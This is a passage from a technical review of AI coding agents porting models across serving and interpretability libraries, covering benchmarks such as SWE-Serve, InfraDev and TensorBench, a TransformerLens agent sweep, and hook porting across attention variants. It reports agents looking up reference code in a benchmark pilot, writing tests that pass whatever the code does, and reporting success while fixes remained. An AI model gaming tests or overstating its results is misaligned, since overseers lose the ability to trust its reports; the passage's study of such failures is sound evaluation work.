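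Three tasks are a small sample, and the totals probably understate what the best agent would achieve because they combine strong and weak models. The agents also had no web access except to Hugging Face for model files. Williams and colleagues added this restriction after agents in a pilot looked up the developers' own code. At the second-highest effort setting, at least one of three models did so on 32.1% of the tasks. This would be cheating on a benchmark, but it is sensible in a real port to start from a correct public implementation. An agent may therefore do better than these scores suggest if another library already supports the model, though a model released that week may not have a public implementation yet.

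There may not yet be a benchmark devoted to adding models to Transformers, vLLM or SGLang. Williams and colleagues compare SWE-Serve with eight other benchmarks, and none has this focus. The closest is ISO-Bench (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), whose 54 tasks come from vLLM and SGLang but all involve making existing code faster. The more recent *ServerBench* (2026) gives an agent eight hours to build a serving system specialized for one model, such as Qwen3.5 9B, and uses SGLang and vLLM as baselines. This tests the related skill of making a particular model run fast, but not the ability to add a new model to an engine that must keep serving many others.

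### Where large changes go wrong

*InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses larger changes. Its 36 tasks come from pull requests (proposed changes that developers review before merging) to vLLM, Megatron-LM (a training library) and verl (a reinforcement learning library). Each pull request changed at least 1,000 lines, and the average was 1,818 lines in 17 files. Most tasks add a feature or improve performance. The paper has no separate category for model support and doesn't report whether any task adds a model.

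Agents had one attempt at each task and two and a half hours to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol solved 14 tasks (38.9%), and the median across the six models was 30.6%. Each model solved exactly one of the ten vLLM tasks. Yet on average the models passed between 74% and 83% of a task's individual tests, which means many of the failed patches did most of what the task required.

Deng and colleagues then examined 1,754 failing test cases from five of the models. The most common problem, found in 48% of the patches, was code that did not fit the program around it. For example, a function no longer matched the code that called it, a tensor had the wrong shape, or a cache kept the wrong data from one call to the next. Problems with stored data are hard to notice because a single call may give the right answer. In a port, an activation cache that isn't cleared between prompts would be hard to notice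 for the same reason, since the results for the first prompt would look correct.

Another 24 patches computed wrong values because the agent had used the wrong algorithm, for example by summing gradients that it should have averaged. Rounding alone did not explain any of these errors. One patch produced a loss of 19.95 when the correct value was zero. An agent that finds a large mismatch in a parity test should therefore look for a wrong formula before it loosens the tolerance.

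Some patches worked only in the engine's default mode. Serving engines often use CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it without rerunning the surrounding Python code. On the four tasks built around CUDA graphs, 60% of the patches had an error that appeared only under a particular condition, compared with 15% on the other tasks. CUDA graphs can also cause problems for steering hooks. A hook attached after the recording may never run, and even if it was present during the recording, later changes to the steering strength may have no effect.

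Agents also find it harder to change the structure of a program than to add to it. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested seven agents on 199 tasks in Scorch, a library that extends PyTorch with better support for sparse tensors, which are mostly zeros. The agents passed between 22.1% and 64.8% of the tasks. The 31 tasks that the two best agents both failed were mostly changes to the library's core, such as a new compiler stage or a new way of organizing nested data. Agents did better at adding operations that followed an existing pattern.

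When a port only requires mapping new module names onto old ones, an agent can follow a pattern already in the code. An agent is more likely to make mistakes when the port requires a deeper change, such as adding Qwen3.5 support to a library written for models with attention in every layer.

The two best agents in TensorBench, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, often succeeded on different tasks. Together they passed 84.4% of the tasks, almost 20 percentage points more than the better agent alone. Asking a second agent from another company to attempt a difficult port could therefore be worth the cost if there are good tests.

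### Tests the agent can see and tests it cannot

An agent can use a visible test to find and fix its mistakes, so it tends to do better on whatever the test covers. TwinHarness, for example, reduced the number of tasks with wrong tensor shapes from 7.3 to 1, because running both versions side by side exposes this error immediately. It did not reduce the number of tasks with weights stored under the wrong names or in the wrong arrangement, which was 28.7 with plain Claude Code and 30 with TwinHarness. Feng and colleagues suggest that unwritten interface conventions are harder to address with this kind of feedback.

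A codebase's own tests can also miss a lot. Of the 36 pull requests in InfraDev, 24 had no test that checked a numerical result. Fifteen were meant to improve performance, and 13 of those had no test that checked whether they did.

Deng and colleagues therefore used an agent to write stricter tests, which they call hidden probes. The agent first wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the developers' tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. One verl task, for example, was to send only the weights that had changed since the last training step. A wrong patch passed the developers' tests even though it sent 65,536 values when only 655 had changed. They kept a probe only if the developers' solution passed it three times in a row and three kinds of code failed it: the old code, all the wrong patches, and a version whose new functions only raised an error.

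The agents being evaluated saw neither set of tests. Of their 216 patches, 102 passed all of the developers' tests, and only 69 of those also passed the probes. GPT-6 Sol solved all seven verl tasks according to the developers' tests, but only three when the probes were included. The same technique would suit a port. The researcher could deliberately move a hook by one layer and see whether any test fails.

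Williams and colleagues report a similar effect from their live-server tests. On the 19 tasks that have these tests, the pass rate was 45.9% with them and 69.4% without them. Removing any tests makes a benchmark easier, so they also tried removing an equal number of other tests on the 12 tasks where this was possible. On average, 16 more patches passed without the live-server tests and 8 more without the others. This is a difference of about 2 percentage points in the pass rate, and the interval around it includes zero. Live-server tests catch many errors that other tests miss, but there is only weak evidence that they catch more than an equal number of other tests.

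TensorBench has the loosest standard for new features because it has no hidden tests for them. The agent writes its own tests and is told not to run the test suite. A run passes if the agent's code passes both those tests and the library's existing ones. Yan and Kjolstad had two language models review every run for tests that would pass regardless of what the code did. Among the runs they could judge, the models found such tests in 25.5% of Qwen3-Coder's and 17.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so these agents' pass rates are probably too high. A researcher who lets an agent write both a port and its tests also risks getting tests that can't detect errors in the port.

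Good work can also fail hidden tests if the agent can't know what they require. When Deng and colleagues replaced their task descriptions with the original ones from GitHub, GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of the 19 Megatron-LM tasks. The GitHub descriptions left out function names that the tests rely on. In a port, the equivalent is an analysis script that looks up activations by name, and the agent needs a list of these names before it starts.

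General advice to the agent might help as well. Based on their failure analysis, Deng and colleagues instructed agents to check every caller of a changed function, compare each new computation with a simple PyTorch version, and repeat their tests with CUDA graphs on. With these instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 of the 19 Megatron-LM tasks, up from 8. This difference could easily be chance, since the agent attempted each task only once.

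### Why these scores cannot be ranked together

| Benchmark | Date | Time limit per task | Best score | Median score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2J-Bench | May 2026, since revised | 3 hours | 0.676 (Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode) | 0.408 | Average similarity to the original, with partial credit |
| TensorBench | June 2026 | 2 hours | 64.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 38.7% | Tasks that pass the existing tests and the agent's own |
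| SWE-Serve | September 2026 | 3.5 hours | 75% (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64% | Tasks that pass every hidden test |
| InfraDev | October 2026 | 2.5 hours | 38.9% (GPT-6 Sol) | 30.6% | Tasks that pass the developers' tests and the hidden probes |

The T2J-Bench median covers the 11 combinations of model and scaffold in the benchmark's main results and leaves out nine others. The table omits TwinHarness because it is the creators' own scaffold.

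The scores measure different things. A reward of 0.676 could come from 63 migrations that are each about two thirds right, none of which would be safe to use, so it does not mean that the agent migrated 68% of the codebases correctly. TensorBench's 64.8% is close to the SWE-Serve median, but it is based on the agent's own tests, which are much easier to pass than SWE-Serve's hidden ones.

An agent's pass rate also depends on which tasks a benchmark includes. Williams and colleagues rejected 28 candidate tasks because agents solved them too often, and 13 because no agent had solved them in early trials. InfraDev left out every change of fewer than 1,000 lines.

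At the same effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66.0% of the tasks in SWE-Serve and 30.6% in InfraDev. The scaffolds differed, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because switching to Codex lowered the model's SWE-Serve score by only about 2 points at the maximum effort setting. The ranking of models can also differ between the benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 points ahead of Kimi K3 in SWE-Serve but tied with it in InfraDev, although Deng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI was serving a degraded version of GPT-5.6 Sol at the time.

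Comparisons within one benchmark are more reliable than comparisons between benchmarks because the agents, time limit and definition of success stay the same. In SWE-Serve, the same 11 models averaged 74.6% on tasks about fast GPU code and number formats, and 42.9% on tasks about models and backends. This gap is better evidence than any overall score in the table that supporting a new model is hard for agents.

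## What practitioners report, from TransformerLens and other projects

No benchmark yet tests whether an agent can add a new architecture to an interpretability library, but TransformerLens has tried using agents to do this on a large scale. Its code repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, includes a July 2026 change called "Architecture Gaps Fable Sweep". Most of its commits name Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as co-author. By a count of the commit messages, the sweep added adapters for 56 model classes and let three more reuse existing adapters.

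### Why adapters suit an agent

Before version 3, TransformerLens had its own implementation of every model it supported. This let the same interpretability code work on all of them, but each new architecture took a lot of effort to add, and any difference from Hugging Face's version was a potential bug. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the replacement, which came out in April with support for 48 architectures. Version 3 runs Hugging Face's own code inside a wrapper called TransformerBridge, which uses the model's adapter to attach hooks under uniform names.

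Writing an adapter is a much smaller job than reimplementing a model, and an agent can compare its result with working code. In the same announcement, Larson, the library's primary maintainer, wrote that he was building a Claude tool to generate the foundation of an adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture. He hoped this would be a first step towards fully automating adapters. According to TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, the project's instructions for agents, Claude Code users can now start the workflow for a given model with the command `/add-model-support`. The repository shows that the developers revised these instructions after two end-to-end tests, before the sweep.

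### From a missing architecture to a working adapter

The work starts with a list of unsupported architectures. TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper* documents a script that collects models from Hugging Face, reads each one's architecture from its configuration, and gives every unsupported architecture a relevancy score. The sweep's commit messages also mention an audit that ranked the missing architectures in tiers and placed Qwen2.5-VL second in the first tier.

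The next step is to read the reference implementation. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* tells developers to read every constructor and forward method and write down the module paths, the order of operations and anything unusual before writing any adapter code. It calls coding before understanding the architecture "the single biggest time-waster".

The developer then copies the closest existing adapter and changes what differs. Many of the sweep's adapters needed few changes. The one for Jais 2, an Arabic-English model family, inherits everything from the adapter for NVIDIA's Nemotron. The adapter for Qwen3.5's mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from the earlier illustration, combines existing code for Gated DeltaNet layers and for a similar set of experts. In TensorBench, agents also did better at this kind of work.

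Other models had no close relative in the library. HyenaDNA, a model of DNA sequences, uses long convolutions in place of attention, and poolside's Laguna has different numbers of attention heads in different layers. For such models, the adapter usually lets Hugging Face's code run the whole block and attaches hooks only to the block's inputs, outputs and some of its matrices.

That choice affects how much the test results mean. The log entries for many of the new adapters include "exact logit parity (0.0)", which means the bridge's logits were identical to the Hugging Face model's. When the bridge recomputes attention itself so that hooks can reach the intermediate values, this is a demanding test, and it exposed some errors in how the library applied rotary embeddings. When the bridge only wraps Hugging Face's module, both sides run the same code, so identical logits are expected and don't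 show that a hook reads the quantity its name suggests.

Two translation models in the sweep, M2M100 and Marian, illustrate the difference. Both multiply their embeddings by the square root of the stream's width. M2M100 does this inside the embedding module, so the hook there reads the scaled values, but Marian does it afterwards, so the hook reads the unscaled ones. At a width of 1,024, the same hook name would give values that differ by a factor of 32, and both adapters would still pass a logit test. In this case the agent noticed the difference and logged it.

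### Tests on tiny and real checkpoints

A tiny random checkpoint has the new architecture but very small, untrained weight matrices, so it runs in seconds on an ordinary processor. Several public checkpoints of this kind were defective. The one for Llama 4 had uninitialized expert weights, and even Hugging Face's own code returned invalid numbers for it. Every public tiny version of GLM-4V lacked an output matrix, so the library filled in a new random one each time it loaded the model. The agent replaced the bad or missing weights with fixed random values.

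For some architectures, such as Laguna and AllenAI's FlexOlmo, the agent built its own tiny model from the configuration. The layers of the tiny Laguna model alternate between four and eight heads, so the test covers the architecture's unusual feature. For FalconMamba, the agent also checked that its test could fail. When it hid the setting that turns on an extra normalization step, the mismatch with Hugging Face rose from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001.

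The main check is a script that runs the adapter next to the Hugging Face model in several phases. TransformerLens' *Model Registry*, another of the project's instruction files for agents, lists the phases and the scores they require:

| Phase | What it checks | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The forward pass matches Hugging Face's | 100% |
| 2 | Hooks fire and gradients flow | 75% |
| 3 | The model still works after optional weight processing | 75% |
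| 4 | Generated text is coherent | None, but a score below 50% adds a warning |
| 7 | Image input works, for some models | 75% |
| 8 | Audio input works, for some models | 75% |

A model that meets the thresholds and passes certain required tests gets the status "verified". According to the same file, a small verified model with a text score well below 100% may still have an error that the system doesn't treat as a failure, and developers should investigate by hand.

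The agent did investigate some low scores. M2M100 scored only 38.6 for text quality, so the agent compared its output with Hugging Face's and found that every token matched. The model needs a token that names the target language, and the test prompt didn't include one. For GIDD, a text diffusion model, the agent recorded that full parity had failed because Hugging Face's version produced invalid numbers on some inputs in that setting. It described the adapter's parity as an open question.

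### What the counts mean

Partway through the sweep, the agent refreshed the project's registry of models and ran the verification script on more of them. The log gives these totals:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a supported architecture | 13,252 | 15,585 |
| Verified models | 1,066 | 1,109 |
| Unsupported architectures on the gap list | 514 | 484 |

The refresh removed 49 entries from the gap list, some of which already had support, and added 19 for new architectures, so the list shrank by only 30. Another 18 adapters appear later in the log, so 484 is probably not the final figure.

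Of the 67 models in the verification run, 46 passed and five timed out. About ten models that take images passed the text phases but still needed the image test. The remaining six or so are consistent with the log's list of failures. Most of the failures came from defective checkpoints or unsupported file formats, but one exposed an error in a new adapter.

The number of verified models rose by 43, although 46 were newly verified. The log doesn't include a reason for the difference. Three of the 46 might already have been in the earlier total, or three older models might have lost their verified status during the refresh. Although the difference is small, someone should recount the registry before relying on either figure.

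A more serious limitation is the size of the models tested. The agent ran them on a CPU at 32-bit precision, with a limit of about 10 billion parameters, or 40 gigabytes of weights. By a count of the log's entries, the sweep registered about 30 larger models without running them, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The adapter for that model matched the reference exactly on a tiny checkpoint, so a researcher porting an experiment to it has a good starting point but would still have to run the first full-size test.

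Mixture-of-experts models got the least testing at full size because most of them are large. The sweep added 14 such classes, but the log includes named pretrained checkpoints that the agent ran for only three. Running one of these, a 6-billion-parameter model from Arcee's AFMoE family, showed that weight folding broke the adapter even though the tiny checkpoint had passed. The other 11 adapters could have similar errors. Some later commits mention further verification without naming the models, so the agent or a developer may since have run models for a few of these 11.

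### Older bugs that the sweep exposed

Adding a new architecture can also expose bugs in the library's existing code. The agent found one while adding ByteDance's Seed-OSS, whose tiny checkpoint has a dropout rate of 0.1. In PyTorch, each module has a flag that controls dropout, and `eval()` sets it to false. The bridge's wrappers passed the new value to the modules inside them but never changed their own flags, so the wrappers stayed in training mode. As a result, wrappers that recomputed attention still applied dropout during inference.

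The same prompt could therefore produce different activations on each run if the model's configuration had a nonzero dropout rate. Models with a rate of zero were unaffected, which would explain how the bug could go unnoticed. A researcher who noticed the variation might have blamed rounding error. The agent fixed the flag and added a test that repeated forward passes on the same input give the same result.

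The second bug was in the code that chooses an adapter. Checkpoints for the MPT family use one of two spellings of the class name, `MPTForCausalLM` or `MptForCausalLM`, and the library recognized only the first. Every checkpoint with the second spelling failed to load, although an adapter existed and the registry listed 11 MPT models as verified. The existing integration test missed this because it built the model directly in code, which skipped the step that reads the class name from a downloaded configuration. The agent added a test for that step with both spellings. A test of a ported experiment should similarly start from the command the researcher will run.

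The registry itself also had a silent error. The code that reads and rewrites an entry had no fields for the text, image and audio scores, so each rewrite erased them. The agent fixed this too, but if a score is missing from an older copy of the registry, someone may still have run the test.

### Errors in the new adapters

The verification script missed some errors. Later in the sweep, a code reviewer suspected that three adapters reshaped bias vectors incorrectly when the library processed the weights. The reviewer isn't identified in the log and may have been a person or another agent. Claude tested each claim by running the code. The StarCoder2 adapter had the suspected error, which silently changed the log probabilities by up to 0.0322, just above the tolerance of 0.03. The GLM adapter crashed, and the GPT-1 adapter was correct.

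According to the log, the script had missed these errors because the sweep ran it with an option that skips comparisons with the library's older implementation. The only tests that covered this kind of weight processing depended on that comparison. The standard command in TransformerLens' guide includes the same option, so other contributors could miss similar errors. A phase 3 score of 100 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks unless the log also shows which tests ran.

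The agent also spent much of the sweep removing duplicated code. For example, it reduced six related adapters from 948 lines to 282 and then reran the verification on several models. But one of these changes made an error harder to see. A function that connects the rotary embedding for component tests used to crash if it couldn't find one, but now returns without doing anything. The agent did this deliberately, noting that it "makes a missing rotary quieter for future models". According to the guide, component tests produce nonsense without this connection, so a future contributor may get a confusing test result instead of a crash.

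The last 25 messages in the log are short and have no line naming Claude as co-author, so a person probably wrote them. Several describe repairs to adapters from the same sweep, including Llama 4, Marian, EXAONE 4 and GLM-4.7-Flash. All four already had perfect phase 1 scores in the log. One of the Marian bugs was in the component tests rather than the adapter, but a good deal of checking and fixing apparently remained after the agent had reported success. Another message describes a new "provisional" status for models verified without a comparison to Hugging Face.

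There is little evidence about how well the adapters have worked since the sweep. Later changes in the TransformerLens repository include removing unused hook names from hybrid architectures, which mix attention with other kinds of layer, and cleaning up the code for BLOOM models. Another change restored parity for OpenAI's gpt-oss and AllenAI's OLMo 3, neither of which was among the sweep's new adapters. None of these descriptions mentions a wrong result from a new adapter. That is only mildly reassuring, because the changes came within weeks of the sweep and few people may have used the rarer models by then.

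### What the log cannot show

The log is unusually detailed, but the agent apparently wrote most of it, including the test scores and the explanations for failures. Some of its claims are easy to check because they give a reproducible number for a public checkpoint. Others, such as the claim that a low score comes from the test prompt and not the adapter, depend more on the agent's judgement.

It also doesn't record how long people spent on instructions and reviews, how much the model use cost, or which adapters the agent started and abandoned, so a researcher can't use it to estimate the time and money a similar project would take. The pass rate of 46 out of 67 is the share of models that passed verification, mostly with adapters that already worked on another checkpoint, so it is not the agent's success rate at writing adapters. The sweep shows that an agent can produce dozens of useful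 adapters with some human help, but not how much help each one took.

TransformerLens was also well prepared for this work, with a written procedure, many adapters to copy and an automatic comparison with a trusted implementation. A typical alignment experiment has none of these for its own probes and scoring code, so an agent porting that code would probably need closer supervision.

### Reports from other projects

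Hugging Face has had model code pass its tests and break later. Its *mlinter* gives an example from pipeline parallelism, which splits a model's layers across several GPUs. Each GPU replaces the layers it doesn't need with empty placeholders, and a forward pass that looked up each layer's attention type crashed when it reached a placeholder. A person had to notice each such problem, often days after the code was merged. The fix was usually a single line, but finding it took hours.

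Only experienced reviewers knew many of the conventions that this code had violated, so Hugging Face wrote them down as rules in a program that inspects code without running it. It designed the program for coding agents as well as people, so an agent can check its own work and add new rules. The same approach could help a research group whose experiments depend on unwritten conventions, such as which layer number counts as the first. Explicit rules would also make up for a weakness of the side-by-side comparisons that Feng and colleagues tested.

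NVIDIA and Modular now publish instructions that agents can load before adding a model to the companies' software. NVIDIA's *Adding New Model Support in Megatron-Bridge* tells the agent to write new code only for computations that the library lacks. One example is normalizing each expert's output before summing, which gives a different result from normalizing the sum. It also tells the agent to call Hugging Face's image and audio encoders directly instead of porting them. This is much the same principle as TransformerBridge, and it reduces the amount of code in which the agent can make mistakes.

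Modular's *model bringup skills*, which users can install in Claude Code and other agents, package a similar workflow for MAX, the company's software for running models. Developers of interpretability tools have also started writing instructions for agents. SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders, includes coding guidelines that forbid loosening a test's tolerance to hide a bug. These documents show that porting with agents has become common enough for projects to plan for it. But they give no success rates, so they add little to the evidence from the TransformerLens sweep about how often an agent's port is correct.

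## Porting hooks and activation caching across attention variants

The code that accesses activations depends more directly on a model's architecture than any other part of an experiment. Before an agent edits this code, someone has to choose the library that connects the experiment to the model, because that choice determines how much work each new architecture requires.

### Three ways to reach the activations

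HookedTransformer, the main class in TransformerLens before version 3, reimplements every model in one common form, so it can't run a new architecture until someone rewrites that architecture's forward pass.

TransformerBridge and a smaller library, nnterp, keep Hugging Face's code and add common module names. nnterp is a thin layer over NNsight, which lets researchers read and edit values inside a model as it runs (Dumas, 2025). A new architecture needs at most a short table of module names, unless the experiment also reads attention probabilities.

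The third option is to hook the raw modules with NNsight or PyTorch. This works as soon as Transformers can run the model, but the experiment's own code has to handle every difference between models. For example, GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h`, while Llama's are at `model.model.layers`.

Raw hooks can also break when the library changes. Since Transformers 4.54, Llama and Qwen layers have returned a tensor instead of a tuple, which Dumas says caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code written for the tuple typically selects `output[0]`, which used to hold the activations for the whole batch but now holds only those for the first prompt. A steering hook that adds its vector to `output[0]` would then steer only the first prompt in a batch of 32.

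nnterp caught this change on the first day because it tests each model when it loads. It checks that outputs have the expected shapes, attention probabilities sum to one, interventions change the output, and skipping layers preserves causality. These tests would not detect a hook on the wrong layer, since neighbouring layers have outputs of the same shape and both affect the result. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* also warns that a model may transform the attention probabilities after the hook has read them.

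Dumas puts nnterp's coverage at 16 architecture families in the abstract and 21 in the body of the paper. The appendix lists 26 model classes that passed the tests, though access to attention probabilities was unfinished for four of them. All 26 have attention in every layer, so the list is no evidence that nnterp works on hybrids such as Qwen3.5. nnterp is probably enough for a probe or steering vector on the residual stream of an ordinary transformer. Experiments on single heads need separate queries, keys and values. TransformerBridge provides these for many models, but they were still future work for nnterp in 2025.

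Switching libraries can change the activation values even if the model stays the same. By default, HookedTransformer folded normalization weights into the next matrix and centred the weights that write to the residual stream. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, TransformerBridge keeps the original weights unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. To use a probe trained on GPT-2 activations from HookedTransformer, the researcher needs to either make that call or retrain the probe.

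Compatibility mode is not safe for every model. It broke the AFMoE adapter in the July sweep because AFMoE normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which makes weight folding invalid. The model's loss rose from 2.34 to 10.87, according to the TransformerLens log, even though the forward-pass, hook and text-quality phases had all passed. But hooks inside a standard gated feed-forward block fire only in compatibility mode with processed weights, according to the TransformerLens class reference, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*. Otherwise, an experiment that edits single neurons in such a block may run without applying the edits.

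### Writing an architecture adapter

An adapter for TransformerBridge has three parts, which TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* describes in detail. The first is a set of configuration values, such as the type of normalization and the number of key-value heads. The second is a map from the library's names to the model's own:

| TransformerLens name | Llama | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
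| `embed` | `model.embed_tokens` | `transformer.wte` |
| `blocks` | `model.layers` | `transformer.h` |
| `attn.q`, `attn.k`, `attn.v` | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` | One joint matrix, `c_attn` |
| `attn.o` | `o_proj` | `c_proj` |
| `mlp.in`, `mlp.out` | `up_proj`, `down_proj` | `c_fc`, `c_proj` |
| `ln_final` | `model.norm` | `transformer.ln_f` |
| `unembed` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

The third part reshapes the weights so that each attention head has its own matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, the query matrix has 4,096 rows, which the adapter divides into 32 heads of 128 rows. The key matrix has 1,024 rows, or 8 heads of 128.

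If the adapter omits the number of key-value heads, the library assumes it equals the number of query heads. It then splits the 1,024 key rows into 32 heads of 32 rows, and the reshape raises no error because the rows divide evenly. TransformerLens lists this as a common pitfall that shows up later as a cryptic shape error during verification. A script that only reads the key weights might never trigger that error. Bias vectors need the same head count, and a wrong count there caused the StarCoder2 error that a reviewer found in the sweep.

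A researcher can add an adapter without modifying TransformerLens. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how to register one from another package, under the class name in the model's configuration file. The adapter can then stay in the experiment's repository, next to its tests.

### What each attention variant changes

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share each key and value head. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing key head 3 (counting from zero) affects query heads 12 to 15. On a model with one key head per query head, the same code runs but affects only query head 3, so the two results are not comparable. The attention layers of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B have only two key heads, each shared by eight query heads, so indexing key head 3 raises an error.

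DeepSeek's models use multi-head latent attention, which compresses the residual stream into short latent vectors and then expands these into queries, keys and values, so there is no single query or key matrix to analyse. TransformerLens' reference page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.mla_attention module* lists new hooks for the latent vectors and keeps the name `hook_q`. This hook now reads the query after expansion and rotary embedding, whereas in an ordinary attention layer it reads the output of the query matrix before the rotary embedding. A script that compares `hook_q` between Llama and DeepSeek would therefore compare Llama queries without position information to DeepSeek queries with it.

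Sliding-window attention lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Hook names and shapes usually stay the same, so old code runs unchanged, but some of its averages across layers become misleading. Suppose an experiment measures how strongly an answer attends to a system prompt 2,000 tokens earlier. In Flint, most layers can see only the previous 512 tokens, so their score is zero whatever the model has learned. The experiment should average over the full-attention layers only.

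Windowed attention can also add positions that are not in the prompt. AllenAI's LED, an encoder-decoder model, pads its encoder input to the size of the window, so the encoder's hooks return 1,024 positions even for a short text. Averaging activations over all of these positions would mostly capture padding.

Some Gemma 4 layers use one projection for both keys and values. In the smaller models, some layers have no key or value matrices and reuse the keys and values of an earlier layer. In *Feat/gemma4 adapters*, huseyincavusbi proposed an adapter that leaves these layers to Hugging Face's attention code. A hook on the keys of such a layer has nothing to attach to. Replacing the keys in the earlier layer can also change every later layer that reuses them, so the edit no longer isolates the effect of one layer.

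Gemma 4 also differs from its predecessors in normalization. Gemma 1 to 3 multiply by one plus the stored weight, while Gemma 4 multiplies by the weight itself. If an agent copied Gemma 3's normalization code into a Gemma 4 port, a stored weight of 0.5 would be applied as 1.5.

When Larson reviewed the proposal, he noticed that the 31-billion-parameter model was repeating phrases such as "expensive and expensive". Either the adapter or the generation settings could be the cause, so he asked to see the same prompts run in plain Hugging Face code. The contributor had verified the two largest models without a Hugging Face reference, so the existing results could not show which was responsible.

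### Linear attention and state-space layers

In the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, each head keeps a matrix S that it updates at every token, in place of an attention pattern. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_delta_net module* gives the update as

S_t = exp(g_t) S_{t−1} + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here k_t and v_t are the token's key and value, β_t is how strongly the head writes them, and g_t is a negative number that sets how fast old content fades. From this formula, the library derives an "effective attention" matrix that estimates how much token j contributes to the output at token i:

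M_ij = (q_i · k_j) β_j exp(g_{j+1} + … + g_i)

The entries of M can be negative and its rows need not sum to one, so a rule such as "count the tokens that receive more than 0.3 attention" cannot be reused for M. M is also approximate, because the layer rescales queries and keys to unit length after the hooks read them.

The formula also appears to leave out the delta rule's subtraction step, in which a head subtracts what S already holds for a key before writing the new value. If two tokens have the same unit-length key, with β = 1 and no fading, the second value replaces the first, but M still shows both tokens contributing. Replacing a token's input and measuring the change in the layer's output is a more direct way to find out which tokens matter.

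Hook names can also be misleading in these layers. `hook_q` reads the query after a short convolution that mixes it with the queries of the preceding few tokens, so the closest match to the old meaning of `hook_q` is `hook_q_pre_conv`. When the model generates text from its stored state, only the hooks on the layer's input and output fire. An experiment that steers the queries would therefore apply the steering to the prompt but not to the generated tokens, which could look like a steering effect that fades quickly.

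State-space layers such as Mamba-2 also carry a running state. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.ssm2_mixer` module offers two versions of effective attention for these layers. The default leaves out the step size, a number the layer computes for each token and head. The other version includes the step size and, together with a direct term from the current token, reconstructs the output of the layer's state-space computation. The two versions can rank tokens differently, so a paper that reports effective attention should specify which version it used.

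### Hook points with no counterpart

Some quantities that older experiments measure don't exist in newer models, or exist only part of the time.

| Old hook point | Where it is missing | Closest replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs to the queries, keys and values | Multi-head latent attention | The latent vectors |
| Residual stream between attention and feed-forward block | Models that run both blocks in parallel, such as Pythia and GPT-J | The two blocks' separate outputs |
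| Attention pattern | Gated DeltaNet and state-space layers | Effective attention, or an intervention on the input |
| Keys and values of every layer | Some Gemma 4 layers | Those of the layer they reuse |
| A single residual stream | Models with several parallel streams, such as Gemma 3n | The stream that is active in that layer |
| Convolution output for generated tokens | Mamba and Mamba-2 | A full forward pass for each new token |

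None of these replacements is equivalent to the original, so the researcher has to decide whether the experiment still tests the same thing. For example, the original experiment may have used the residual stream between the attention and feed-forward blocks to test which one introduces a lie. In Pythia, both blocks take the same input, so there is no intermediate point to test. The ported experiment has to compare the two outputs directly, and its results are not strictly comparable with the old ones.

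To get the script running, an agent may instead connect the missing name to another tensor of the same shape. This mistake is easy to make, and even TransformerLens' own documentation is inconsistent about the intermediate stream. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* equates it with the hook on the attention block's output, while the class reference uses the same name for the input to the second normalization, which is the correct place in a Llama-style layer. Both tensors have one vector of the stream's width per token, but the attention output contains only what that block adds to the stream.

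### A rotary error in numbers

The rotary embedding divides a query or key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Models differ in which numbers form a pair. The half-split convention pairs each number in the first half of the vector with the corresponding one in the second half, while the adjacent-pair convention pairs neighbours.

In a simple example, the vector at position 1 is (1, 2, 3, 4). The first pair turns by 90 degrees per position and the second pair does not turn. A 90-degree rotation changes a pair (a, b) into (−b, a).

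| Convention | First pair | Second pair | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-split (Llama) | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | (−3, 2, 1, 4) |
| Adjacent-pair (ERNIE 4.5) | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | (−2, 1, 3, 4) |

Both results have the same shape and the same length (√30), so checking shape or length would not reveal a mistake, but the attention scores differ. If the rotated vector is a query and the token at position 0 has the key (1, 2, 3, 4), which does not rotate, their dot product is 20 under the half-split convention and 25 under the other. Attention divides the dot product by 2, the square root of the head size, which gives scores of 10 and 12.5.

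If the token at position 1 has the same key, its score is 15 under both conventions, because the query and key rotate by the same angles. After the softmax, the earlier token receives 0.7% of the attention under the half-split convention and 7.6% under the adjacent-pair convention. A one-token prompt would not reveal the error, because the token's attention weight is always one.

This error occurred when the agent in the TransformerLens sweep added Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. The bridge's code for recomputing attention always used Llama's half-split function, but ERNIE uses adjacent pairs, and the mismatch moved its logits by up to 13.6. Changing the difference between two tokens' logits by that much multiplies their relative odds by about 800,000. Comparing the logits with Hugging Face's made the error obvious, but someone running an experiment that only read activations would have had no warning.

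The bridge's code for latent attention had a related bug. It read the configuration flag `rope_interleave`, which indicates that the model uses interleaved pairs, but never applied it. The agent found the bug while adding GLM-4.7-Flash. On a tiny random checkpoint, the attention output differed from the original by only about 0.005. DeepSeek-V3 has the flag on by default, so the bug also affected the existing code for testing its components. The integration tests for DeepSeek passed unchanged after the fix, so they probably could not have detected the bug.

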